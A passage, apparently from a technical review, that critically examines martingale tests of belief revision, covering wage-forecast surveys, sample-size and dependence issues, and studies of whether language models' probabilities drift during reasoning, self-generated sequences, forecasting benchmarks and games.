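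Brown and Chan show that only errors in the earlier forecast affect the average excess movement. In the last section's formula, (2q(t) − 1)(q(t) − q(t+1)), the later error appears once and averages out, but the earlier error is squared and doesn't. The Martingale Score has the same feature, so a researcher who can run only a few repeated queries should use them on the earlier forecast. The survey's wage ranges changed between interviews, so Brown and Chan fitted a curve to each person's later answers to convert them to the earlier ranges. This kept the fitting error in the later forecasts, where it would distort the average least.

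Brown and Chan then simulated rational people who misreported their earlier beliefs. To match the survey, each person's errors had to total 116 percentage points across the six ranges, out of a possible 200. For example, someone who believed that one range had a 70% chance would have to report 12% and spread the other 58 points over the rest. They conclude that noise is unlikely to be the only explanation. The 116-point figure assumes that everyone makes errors of the same size and truly considers all six ranges equally likely. If some people make larger errors than others, the average error needed to match the survey is lower.

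Even if noise is ruled out, people may not overreact by 418%. Brown and Chan acknowledge that a rational person with wrong starting beliefs can also fail the test. Each survey also asked about a new four-month period, so the two answers are forecasts of different offers. The martingale property still applies if each person's job prospects stay the same, but not if someone gets promoted or changes career between surveys. Brown and Chan found no significant change in the wages offered across the whole group, but the overall pattern could stay much the same if some people's prospects rose while others' fell.

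### Questions that are not independent

A large dataset may contain little independent evidence, even if every forecast is recorded perfectly. If a researcher asks a model 100 questions 20 times each, the 2,000 answers cover only 100 events. The repeated answers reduce readout noise, but they don't show how the model would have responded to different news.

Different questions may also share the same news, like the 200 AI forecasts that one product release raised in an earlier example. Suppose the 200 revisions are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The number of independent revisions that would give an equally precise average is

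200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 9.6

More questions of the same kind could never raise this above 10. Adding unrelated topics and following them through several periods would be a better use of the budget.

Clustered standard errors, which Augenblick and Rabin used for the forecasting tournament, allow for this dependence. They don't work well with only a few groups of related revisions, and they don't correct for news that affects every question in the dataset. Akke et al. used a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random. It draws whole datasets first, then models, prompts and individual runs within them. Their comparison of two ways to measure beliefs used 673,702 probabilities from only six datasets. For the Martingale Score, He et al. suggest a t-test. In its ordinary form, this test assumes that the revisions are independent and equally variable,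 so it can make a result look more certain than it is.

Running many tests also produces false positives, which is a separate problem from dependence. Akke and colleagues addressed it with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the reported findings below 5%. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with rising cutoffs, which for 40 tests would be 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.375% and so on up to 5%. The largest p-value below its cutoff counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones.

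### How much data is enough?

The number of revisions is a poor guide to the effective sample size. In the earlier example, an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who updates daily makes hundreds of tiny downward revisions, nearly all with negative excess movement. An ordinary test of the average excess movement would strongly reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational, even though a rational forecaster would produce this pattern in half of all such years.

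Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the test only if total movement across the dataset is at least 3. For questions followed until the outcome, this takes about 12 questions whose forecasts start at 50%, 34 that start at 90%, or 300 that start at 99%. They chose this minimum by simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of rational revisions. With that minimum, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gave false alarms less than 10% of the time in 97% of the mixtures. With a minimum of 0.5, this held in only 73%.

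Noise can make the rule fail because it counts as movement. With 5-point noise, 600 revisions would give a total movement of 3 even if the true forecasts never changed. The rule also doesn't guarantee a reliable test. In another simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, rational forecasters started at 50% and received clues that were right 95% of the time. With 30 questions, total movement should average about 7.5, but the test still gave a false alarm 15% of the time. The false alarm rate was 35% with 10 questions and fell to the intended 5% only with 100.

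Tests on small samples also miss real errors. The 63% detection rate for modest underreaction in the last section was for 100 questions. The rate fell to 25% with 30 questions and 13% with 10, and the figures for overreaction were almost the same. A study of 30 questions that finds no violation is weak evidence that the forecaster is rational.

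## Do language models' beliefs drift when no new evidence arrives?

A language model can revise its forecast without learning anything new about the world, for example by writing out its reasoning or reading its own earlier answers. The theorem about logical inductors suggests that thinking may change a forecast, but nobody should be able to predict the average direction of the change. Researchers have tested language models against this standard in both situations.

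### Chain of thought and debate

He et al. studied six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper.

The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposite side. He et al. ran each combination with no standing instructions, with a prompt to be critical of existing beliefs, and with a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for those beliefs. A judge model, GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and recorded a probability after each step. He et al. used these probabilities to calculate the Martingale Score, which is the slope from regressing each revision on the earlier forecast.

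With chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. For paper review, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but this matches the average of the slopes' absolute values. The average is 0.057 when the three negative slopes keep their signs.

These slopes are per step, so their effect can build up. If the average revision is zero at 50%, a forecast that starts at 60% would reach about 62% after five steps at the forecasting slope and about 66% at the r/ChangeMyView slope. The table of results lists slopes without intercepts, so it doesn't show whether the average revision is zero at 50%.

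Averaging the published chain-of-thought slopes over the six models shows how much the prompts mattered.

| Prompt | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Critical thinking | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Prior-conforming | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

The prior-conforming prompt is a useful check on the method, because a model told to argue only for its existing belief should score high on a measure of entrenchment. The prompt doubled the average slope in forecasting. But in paper review it produced all three of the negative slopes, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3 and −0.086 for GPT-4o, both statistically significant. Something other than entrenchment must therefore be affecting the paper-review scores.

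DeepSeek R1 had the least entrenchment overall. Its slopes on r/ChangeMyView averaged 0.051, against 0.112 for the other five models. It was also the only one of the six trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This may be why it did better, but one model is little evidence, and He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically. We therefore can't infer much from these results about the reasoning models of 2026.

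Debate on forecasting questions showed no significant effect in any of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Twelve of the slopes were negative, and the average was −0.010. From a regression on all their data, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. In paper review, however, the slopes averaged 0.143 with debate, higher than with chain of thought.

A slope near zero in a debate is also hard to interpret. If the judge's probability rises after one side speaks and falls after the other replies, high probabilities will tend to precede falls. This pushes the slope down and could hide some entrenchment, which would push it up. The debate revisions did cluster around two values instead of one, as we would expect if the two sides pulled the judge in opposite directions.

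The paper-review prompts included the abstract, the reviewers' comments and the rebuttals. The model had all of this before it began to reason, so it received no new information while reasoning. But if it discusses the reviews one at a time, the recorded probabilities may move as if new evidence were arriving. In the other two domains, the model had only the question and what it had learned in training. A debater also reads its opponent's arguments, but these come from a copy of the same model.

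### What the judge's scores can show

Independent readout noise can't explain the positive slopes, because it lowers the Martingale Score. But the slopes could arise if the judge assigns more extreme probabilities when only the tone has become more confident.

Suppose a model would give 80% on one question and 20% on another whenever asked, but it words its openings cautiously. The judge might read the openings as 70% and 30% but read the conclusions correctly. The recorded revisions would be +10 and −10 points, giving a slope of +0.5 even though the model's forecasts never changed. A much smaller error would produce the slopes that He and colleagues found. If the judge reads each step as 9% closer to 50% than the next, the slope is about 0.1. A researcher could test this explanation by stopping the reasoning after each step and asking the model for a probability.

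The judge's instructions create two further problems. The judge must give its own probability "as an independent third-party observer", not the probability that the reasoning expresses. Even the starting forecast is the judge's own opinion of the question. The Martingale Score therefore measures how the judge's beliefs change as it reads the model's reasoning. This might help explain the negative slopes in paper review. If the judge starts at 70% for acceptance and the model argues only for rejection, that high starting forecast will tend to fall.

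The judge also receives the whole list of steps at once. The instructions tell it to use only the current and earlier steps for each probability, but it may not manage to ignore the conclusion. An early score that partly anticipates a later one will predict the direction of the revision, even for a coherent forecaster. Suppose the true forecasts have a variance of 0.05 across questions and typically move 10 points per step. If each recorded score lies a fifth of the way towards the next forecast, the slope is

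(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.05 + 0.2² × 0.1²) ≈ 0.032

which is close to the average that He and colleagues found in forecasting. Nobody has measured how much the judge anticipates the conclusion, so this shows only that a modest amount would matter. Giving the judge one step at a time would prevent it.

He and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its scores with those of other models and two people.

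| Compared with GPT-4o | Problems | Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator 1 | 20 | 195 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3,834 | 24,921 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 283 | 2,015 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 373 | 1,688 | 0.75 |
| Human evaluator 2 | 18 | 173 | 0.72 |

They conclude that judge bias is highly unlikely to explain their results. The correlations show that the judges mostly agree about which answers the reasoning favours, but the judges could still share a bias. The human evaluators did the same task as the models, so they too could see how the reasoning ended. Recalculating the slopes with each judge's scores would be a better check.

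Most of the disagreement between judges probably persists from step to step and so cancels out of the revisions. For example, one judge may consistently find a proposal more plausible than another does. If the disagreement were instead independent error at each step, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that a quarter of the variance in the scores was noise, and a coherent forecaster would have a slope of about −0.25, but the observed slopes are positive.

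A positive slope can also mean that good reasoning corrects overly cautious first answers. He and colleagues found a small tendency for reasoning to move the recorded probabilities towards the right answer. In their forecasting data, however, higher scores were associated with worse accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The study gives good evidence that the recorded probabilities drift predictably during chain-of-thought reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models' own forecasts do.

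### Continuing a series of coin tosses

Researchers can avoid using the judge by studying how a model continues a simple series of data. Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt lists the results of 50 coin tosses, a model can use them to estimate the chance of heads on the next toss. Several earlier papers had explained this ability as approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested that explanation by letting models extend a series with their own samples.

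Let p(n) be the model's probability of heads on toss n+1, given the first n tosses. Suppose we sample toss n+1 from that probability, add it to the prompt, and compute p(n+1). By the law of total expectation, the average of p(n+1) over the possible samples is the model's probability of heads on toss n+2, given the first n tosses. This is true of any model that generates one toss at a time. But tosses n+1 and n+2 are different events, so it doesn't yet follow that the average of p(n+1) equals p(n).

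The missing step is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the same results is equally likely. Independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, since learning that there were three heads and two tails tells us everything that matters about the five tosses. If the order is irrelevant, toss n+2 must have the same probability of heads as toss n+1, given the first n. Therefore

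E[p(n+1) | first n tosses] = p(n)

A Bayesian who starts with every possible bias equally likely, and then sees three heads in five tosses, gives heads a probability of 4/7, or 57.1%. If the next toss is simulated from that prediction, a head would raise the probability to 62.5% and a tail would lower it to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 57.1%, so the expected belief doesn't change. A model that instead moved to 70% after a head and 50% after a tail would average 61.4%, so its belief would drift upward by 4.3 points on average because of data it generated itself.

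Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination" and illustrate it with a clinical trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, a drug company uses a language model to generate the outcomes of the remaining 50, and repeats this many times to decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, but if the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's outcome first or last.

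The experiments used coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and records of a fictional disease that was more common among people with fever. The prompts stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. For coins and numbers, each model generated 200 continuations. Falck and colleagues checked whether the average result changed between the first and second halves of a continuation, and whether each sample resembled the next one more than it resembled later ones. They compared the results with the range in which a Bayesian forecaster's results would fall 95% of the time.

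Most models passed when they generated only 25 tosses after 50 real ones, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100. In a longer test, open models generated 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones, and the share of heads kept drifting upward.

The other tasks produced clearer failures. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test, and GPT-3.5 failed in other settings. The variance of GPT-3.5's numbers was 0.71, but it should have been above 1, because the known variance was 1 and uncertainty about the mean adds to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the disease records.

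These two models performed worst overall, and were the only ones tested whose developer had trained them to follow instructions. The largest GPT-3 model, which is similar to GPT-3.5 but without this training, came closer to Bayesian behaviour. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have made the problem worse, but they didn't test this directly. Training a small GPT-3 model further on similar data improved its results, though it still failed some checks.

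Even a model that is nearly right can easily fail the longer tests. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each toss, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on numbers and disease records remained, so occasional lapses over long continuations can't explain all the results. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

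### Approximately Bayesian predictions

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail the exact tests, but argue that the size of the failures matters more. They measure it by how many extra bits are needed to encode the next symbol with the model's probabilities instead of a Bayesian forecaster's. For comparison, recording a fair coin toss takes one bit.

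After 256 examples, the extra loss on a sequence of zeros and ones was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively. These figures are for adjusted predictions, which mix the model's probabilities with a 1% share of equal probabilities so that none is zero. For the smaller model with two symbols, the adjusted probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by about 4 percentage points on average.

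A model could get close to the Bayesian answer after 256 examples just by copying the observed frequencies, so Chlon and colleagues also looked at shorter prompts. After a single example, the observed frequency of every other symbol is zero, but the models' predictions, averaged over orderings, still gave unseen symbols substantial probability, as a Bayesian would. The averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

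Chlon and colleagues also measure the cost of sensitivity to order. If the order of the examples is irrelevant, the Bayesian forecast is the same for all orderings, and

average cost of one ordering = cost of the averaged forecast + cost of sensitivity to order

The last term is never negative, so averaging a model's forecasts over several orderings of the same examples can't increase the expected loss, and it reduces the loss if the forecasts differ. This is a practical remedy when a prompt lists evidence in no particular order.

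A model's forecasts can be noticeably incoherent even when its excess log loss relative to a Bayesian forecaster is small. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound that, for an average excess of 0.020 bits per toss, allows a root-mean-square difference of up to about 17 percentage points between the forecasts from two orderings. The actual differences may be much smaller. Their main measurements score one prediction at a time after real examples, whereas Falck and colleagues let models continue from their own output. If the 0.020 extra bits per toss accumulated over 100 tosses, they would total 2 bits, so the Bayesian forecaster would typically give the whole sequence about four times as much probability as the model does.

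The two studies' conclusions are therefore compatible, because a model can be close enough to Bayesian for a single prediction and still drift when it builds a long sequence from its own predictions. Chlon and colleagues' measurement is the relevant one for a user who wants only the next symbol, but the drift matters in the clinical trial because the company relies on the whole sequence.

### Asking one question a hundred times

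Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to ordinary questions in *From Drift to Coherence*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They asked models to answer one multiple-choice question 100 times in a single response, a method they call prompted predictive resampling. The model writes one letter per line, and each new answer can depend on the earlier ones because they remain in its context. Since the answers are single letters, the researchers could read their exact probabilities from the model's output without a judge.

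Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities changed markedly over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The model received no new information about the question during that time, so anyone who had seen earlier runs could have predicted the average change. Kim and colleagues found the same early drift in OLMo 3 7B and the larger OLMo 3.1 32B.

*Position* (2025) reports something similar for prior-fitted networks, which developers train on artificial datasets to make Bayesian predictions. The standard deviation of their predictions fell slightly over the first few self-generated samples and then stabilised.

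In the coin-toss experiments, by contrast, short continuations mostly passed and long ones failed. One likely reason is that those prompts began with at least 20 real tosses, while the multiple-choice prompts began with no previous answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first few answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, since they repeat when it is confident and vary when it is unsure. Once the context contains enough answers, further ones change the probabilities less.

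A stable average doesn't prove that the model is coherent, because predictable rises after some histories can cancel predictable falls after others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also compared the probabilities for the next answer with those for later answers, given the same history.

A model can satisfy the martingale property and still become certain without new evidence. For example, it could choose A or B with equal probability and then repeat its first choice forever. Its probability of A would go from 50% to 100% or 0% equally often, so the expected revision would be zero, but its certainty would come from an answer it generated itself. The prompts in the experiment ruled this out by telling the model to generate each answer independently and disregard earlier ones. A model that did this fully would give the same probabilities on every line, so the experiment partly tests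 whether the model follows instructions.

The early drift is a reason to measure readout noise by repeating the question in separate conversations. Within one conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones, so averaging them may add bias as well as reduce noise.

### Seed answers and fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the drift. In one, they asked the question several times in separate conversations and put those "seed answers" at the start of the long response. This gave the model some context from the beginning, and the early drift largely disappeared. The effect on accuracy was also large. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on three multiple-choice tests: CommonsenseQA, the science test AI2-ARC, and TinyMMLU, a short version of a general knowledge test. The untuned model's answers came from averaging over long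 runs.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0 | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| One seed answer | 74.0 | 77.8 | 59.2 |
| Five seed answers | 78.0 | 80.7 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed answer | 78.0 | 81.5 | 62.3 |
| Fine-tuned, five seed answers | 77.0 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| Ordinary question | 78.0 | 80.5 | 61.2 |

Without seed answers, the probabilities settled at values much less accurate than the model's ordinary answers. With five of those ordinary answers as seeds, accuracy returned almost exactly to its ordinary level. A simple explanation is that the model largely followed the seeds.

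The 28-point rise in accuracy on CommonsenseQA shows that seeding changed the average final belief. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves this average unchanged, by the law of total expectation. Their argument would hold if the seeds came from the same distribution as the answers they replace, but the seeds came from the ordinary prompt.

The other remedy was further training with a "self-consistency loss", a penalty for differences between the model's early and later predictions. The training procedure picks two positions among the next six answers and estimates the average probabilities at each. With a as an answer option, the penalty is

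−Σ p_late(a) × log p_early(a)

where the sum runs over all the options. The procedure holds the later probabilities fixed, so training moves the early ones towards them. It needs no correct answers. Kim and colleagues trained on CommonsenseQA questions, and the drift also fell on the other two tests. Combining the training with seed answers reduced it most.

They also prove that the drift is limited when the probabilities differ little between positions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the divergence between any two positions is at most ε, no answer's probability can drift by more than √(ε/2) on average. A divergence of 0.005, for example, allows an average drift of at most 5 percentage points. The proof assumes that training succeeds at every position, but the actual training covered only the next six answers.

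The effect on calibration was mixed. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, a common measure of calibration, was 10.7 points for ordinary questions on CommonsenseQA. With five seed answers, this gap rose to 19.7 points in the original model but fell to 6.7 points in the fine-tuned one. On TinyMMLU, the gap was 24.6 points for ordinary questions, 12.8 with five seeds, and 15.7 with five seeds and fine-tuning.

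In a preliminary experiment, Kim and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B to write a series of full solutions to mathematics and science problems. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and compared the averages at different points in the series. The solutions changed more at the beginning than later on, and seed solutions made them settle sooner. The experiment measured changes in the solutions' content rather than in the probability of an answer, so it can't show how much the model's forecasts drifted.

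The fine-tuning may also have a drawback that Kim and colleagues did not test for. A model can reduce the self-consistency loss by ignoring the answers already in its context. That is reasonable when the answers are its own samples, but a model that learned to ignore its context more generally would respond too little to real evidence.

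## Do language models react too much or too little to new evidence?

Studies have reported language models reacting both too much and too little to new evidence. One study concluded that small open models barely responded to news headlines, while another found that five much larger models overreacted to laboratory results. In a third, models playing repeated games reacted by about the right amount at first but too little later. These studies used different models and tasks, and they measured overreaction and underreaction against different standards.

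### Small models reading the news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that news might have arrived, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the title and headline of the article most similar to the comment. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened, without news, and another as of the article's date, with the headline in the prompt.

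Three of the models were small versions of DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other three were Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes without R1's training in reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often revised in the right direction but by much too little.

The results only weakly support the first half of this conclusion. The benchmark classes every revision as up, down or still, so random guessing would match the crowd a third of the time. When the models stated probabilities, they matched the crowd in only 22% to 35% of pairs. When Yuan and colleagues asked for the direction alone, the best model reached 49%. But the two larger reasoning models strongly favoured "still", which scores well if the crowd often leaves its forecast unchanged.

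The answer scale may explain part of the low agreement. The models gave scores from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express small revisions, but any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a movement. If the crowd went from 40% to 41%, a model that sensibly kept the same score was marked wrong.

The evidence on the size of revisions is also indirect. The average squared difference between a model's revision and the crowd's was between 0.023 and 0.027, or a typical gap of 15 or 16 points. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that moves 20 points when the crowd moves 5 gets the same error as one that moves 5 when the crowd moves 20. The models' forecasts were also further from the crowd's after the news than before it. This could have happened because the models stayed put while the crowd moved, or because they moved the wrong way. A model that never revises would be a useful comparison, but the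 main results don't include one.

Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probability P before making the comparison, using

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = ln(2P) / ln 2

The formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. A crowd revision from 50% to 90% therefore counts as 20 points instead of 40, which makes the reported gaps hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues describe P as the crowd's probability for the correct outcome, but the model's forecast is its probability of "yes". If they applied the formula literally, it would reverse the direction of the crowd's revisions on every question that resolved "no".

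### What the crowd can't show

Yuan and colleagues chose the crowd as their benchmark because they thought scoring revisions against outcomes would penalize a model for being properly uncertain. It does on a single question, but not on average over many. If events that justify a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, forecasting 70% gives the best average Brier score.

Judging a model against the crowd rewards it for copying the crowd's mistakes. A crowd's average forecast can move too slowly, although individual forecasters may move too much, as in the tournament that Augenblick and Rabin studied.

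The crowd also had more information than the model. Suppose the crowd's forecast rises from 30% to 60% over three months as ten reports appear, and the model sees only the last headline, which by itself justifies a rise of 5 points. A 5-point revision would be correct, but EvolveCast would record an error of 25 points before rescaling. Yuan and colleagues partly tested this by giving the reasoning models all the collected headlines since the question opened. Agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one, so missing headlines can't be the whole explanation.

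Two forecasters who start from different probabilities should revise them by different amounts in response to the same evidence. News that doubles the odds moves a forecast of 50% to 67%, but a forecast of 90% only to 95%.

EvolveCast doesn't test whether a model's revisions were predictable from its earlier forecasts, so it isn't a martingale test. A model that matches every revision the crowd makes will share any drift in the crowd's forecasts, and a model can disagree with the crowd without drifting. A researcher could calculate a Martingale Score from the same pairs of forecasts, but would need to add dates on which nothing happened, because EvolveCast includes only dates when someone commented. On a question with a deadline, a rational forecast falls during quiet periods, so leaving them out could make a coherent forecaster appear to drift upward.

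### Larger models choosing experiments

Akke and colleagues used martingale tests in a setting where evidence arrives in a fixed sequence. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched for the best chemical reaction, protein or material. In one dataset, a reaction consists of a base, a solvent, a concentration, a temperature and a ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst), with 1,728 possible combinations. In each of ten rounds, the model chose five combinations and then received their measured results from a published table. The analysis of the models' beliefs covered 1,350 such searches across six datasets.

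The researchers read the models' beliefs in two ways. The first measure came from the judge model described earlier, which read the reasoning in each round and split a probability of 100% among the options for each component. The second measure ignored the reasoning and counted the model's choices. If a component has n options and the model picks b combinations, an option that appears k times receives the belief

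(k + 1) / (n + b)

With 12 ligands and five combinations, a ligand that the model used three times gets 4/17, or 24%, and one it didn't use gets 1/17, or 6%. Adding 1 to each count keeps unused options from getting zero.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.76, and both indicated overreaction. After correction for readout noise, excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative in every round, for all models and datasets. This means the models' beliefs moved more than their gain in certainty justified, and high probabilities tended to fall afterward.

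The model's beliefs changed about three times as much after the first set of results as in later rounds. The first results may also be the most informative, so the larger change isn't by itself an error. Akke and colleagues interpret it as the data replacing most of the model's prior beliefs.

A wrong starting belief could produce the same pattern. If a model starts at 80% for a ligand that turns out to be poor, its belief should fall sharply. The researchers' calibration check doesn't settle whether the beliefs were overconfident, because it compared the probability that an option was the best with the share of options that were "good", defined as the top third. For a component with 20 amino acids, the average belief must be 5%, while about a third of the options count as good, so a gap of about 28 points would appear however accurate the beliefs were.

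The agreement between reasoning and choices is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the judge could usually see in the reasoning which combinations the model was about to choose. The judge didn't just copy them, since in 35% of rounds the model didn't choose any option that the judge had rated most probable. But choices aren't the same as beliefs, because a good experimenter who has tested one ligand thoroughly will turn to others. That ligand's share of the choices can then fall predictably even if the experimenter's opinion of it hasn't changed. The noise correction may not remove this effect, because it assumes that errors are independent from round to round.

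Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran an experiment on similar tasks that suggested almost the opposite. When they shuffled the results among the experiments, open models performed no worse, so they concluded that the models were insensitive to feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose combinations close to those already listed in the prompt, whatever the results. Shuffling the results doesn't change that list, so even a model that responds to feedback might perform just as well.

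### Forecasts over the life of a market

Prediction markets provide a long series of dated prices for one event, so they are well suited to studying how models revise forecasts. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from the American exchange Kalshi. Each model forecast each market at five points between opening and closing, with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models couldn't see the market price, and the search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date.

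Lee and colleagues measure skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive value means the model beat the market price, and −0.8 means its Brier score was 80% higher than the market's. The table shows four of the models with web search.

| Share of the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.17 | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
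| 25% | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| 50% | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| 75% | −0.17 | −0.60 | −0.51 | −1.02 |
| 99% | −0.83 | −0.96 | −0.73 | −1.33 |

A model's skill relative to the market can fall even while its forecasts improve. Suppose the market's Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while a model's falls from 0.166 to 0.091. The model's error has almost halved, but its skill drops from +0.17 to −0.82. The decline shows that the market's forecasts improved faster. The models may have responded too weakly to the evidence they found, or they may have missed information the traders had.

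The models did respond to some of the late evidence. Web search raised skill by an average of 0.06 at the first checkpoint and 1.18 at the last, although the market's small late errors magnify the second figure. Searching lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and checkpoint. Claude's forecasts were best when it made four to seven searches and worse when it made more than twelve, though it may have searched more on harder questions.

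Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ran a similar benchmark, Prophet Arena, in which the models did see the latest market prices. Every model received the same news sources, and the main evaluation covered 1,367 events. Some models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market was more accurate in the last three hours. Lack of information can't easily explain this, because a model could have matched the market's score by copying the price. The models must have made their late forecasts worse by departing from it.

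In a closer look at 100 of the events, models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market when its price was near 0% or 100%. Llama 4 Scout rarely went close to 100% even when the price did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the price more closely.

Yang and colleagues plotted this comparison only for markets that resolved "yes". Sorting by outcome can bias a comparison, and here it should have pushed the models' forecasts above the price. If prices are calibrated, a rational forecaster who knows the price and something more will, on average, forecast above the price for events that happen, as the formula p + V/p in the section on visible trends shows, with the price as p. The models' forecasts were below the price instead, which suggests that they gave it too little weight.

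The market may have been overconfident, though. Its average calibration error on the full set of events was 6.9 points, against 4.2 for GPT-5 and 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the models' caution about extreme prices may have been justified. Yang and colleagues say that news sources "drive" forecasts to be more conservative, but the plots don't compare forecasts with and without the sources. The models could be avoiding extreme probabilities in general rather than responding to evidence.

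None of these forecasting studies calculates excess movement. Akke and colleagues do, but for beliefs about experiments, not forecasts of world events. The TimeSeek forecasts would suit such a test because, with web search, each model made five dated forecasts for each of 150 markets with known outcomes. The forecasts made without search would be a useful comparison because the model receives no news between checkpoints, so any movement would come from readout noise or the change in date.

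### Updating beliefs in games

Games make it possible to calculate how much a forecaster should revise. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games, including a repeated game in which the opponent was one of two types. If one type plays action A 75% of the time and the other 25%, each A should triple the odds of the first type, so two in a row should move a forecast from 50% to 75% and then to 90%.

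Sobotka and colleagues asked the models to state their beliefs. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the hidden facts of the game from the language model's internal activity. They call the probe's output an "internal belief", but it is what an observer can decode from that activity. In four of five tasks, the probe was more accurate than the model's stated answer.

They then plotted each change in the logarithm of the odds against the change that Bayes' rule required. A slope of 1 means that revisions are the right size on average. At a slope of ½, the first A would move the forecast only from 50% to 63%. For Llama's internal beliefs in the repeated game, the slope fell from about 1 to below 1, and the other models and games showed a similar decline. The correlation between actual and correct revisions also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10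 in the repeated game and by turn 3 in the other two. In early rounds, the models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than their internal beliefs did, and they followed it even less closely later.

Sobotka and colleagues describe this as underreaction, but forgetting could produce the same falling slope. Suppose a forecaster gives each new action exactly the right weight but loses a tenth of its accumulated log-odds every round. In the example above, its slope is 1 in the first round because it has nothing to forget. By the tenth round, its existing belief and the new action usually both favour the true type. Forgetting pulls the belief back towards even odds, so the net revision looks too small. The slope is then about 0.85 and eventually falls to 0.75. This kind of forgetting is base-rate neglect, which causes too much movement, whereas underreaction causes too little. A researcher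 could separate the two by including the earlier log-odds in the regression.

Some evidence suggests that the models retain some parts of the history better than others. When Sobotka and colleagues tried to decode the opponent's past actions from Llama's internal activity in round 15, they could recover the first and most recent actions most easily and those in the middle least easily.

The logarithmic scale also makes late errors look larger than they are in practice. After many rounds, a correct forecast might go from 99% to 99.7%, which roughly triples the odds, as a move from 50% to 75% does. A model that stays at 99% fails to update, but its forecast is off by only 0.7 percentage points.

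### Why do the findings differ?

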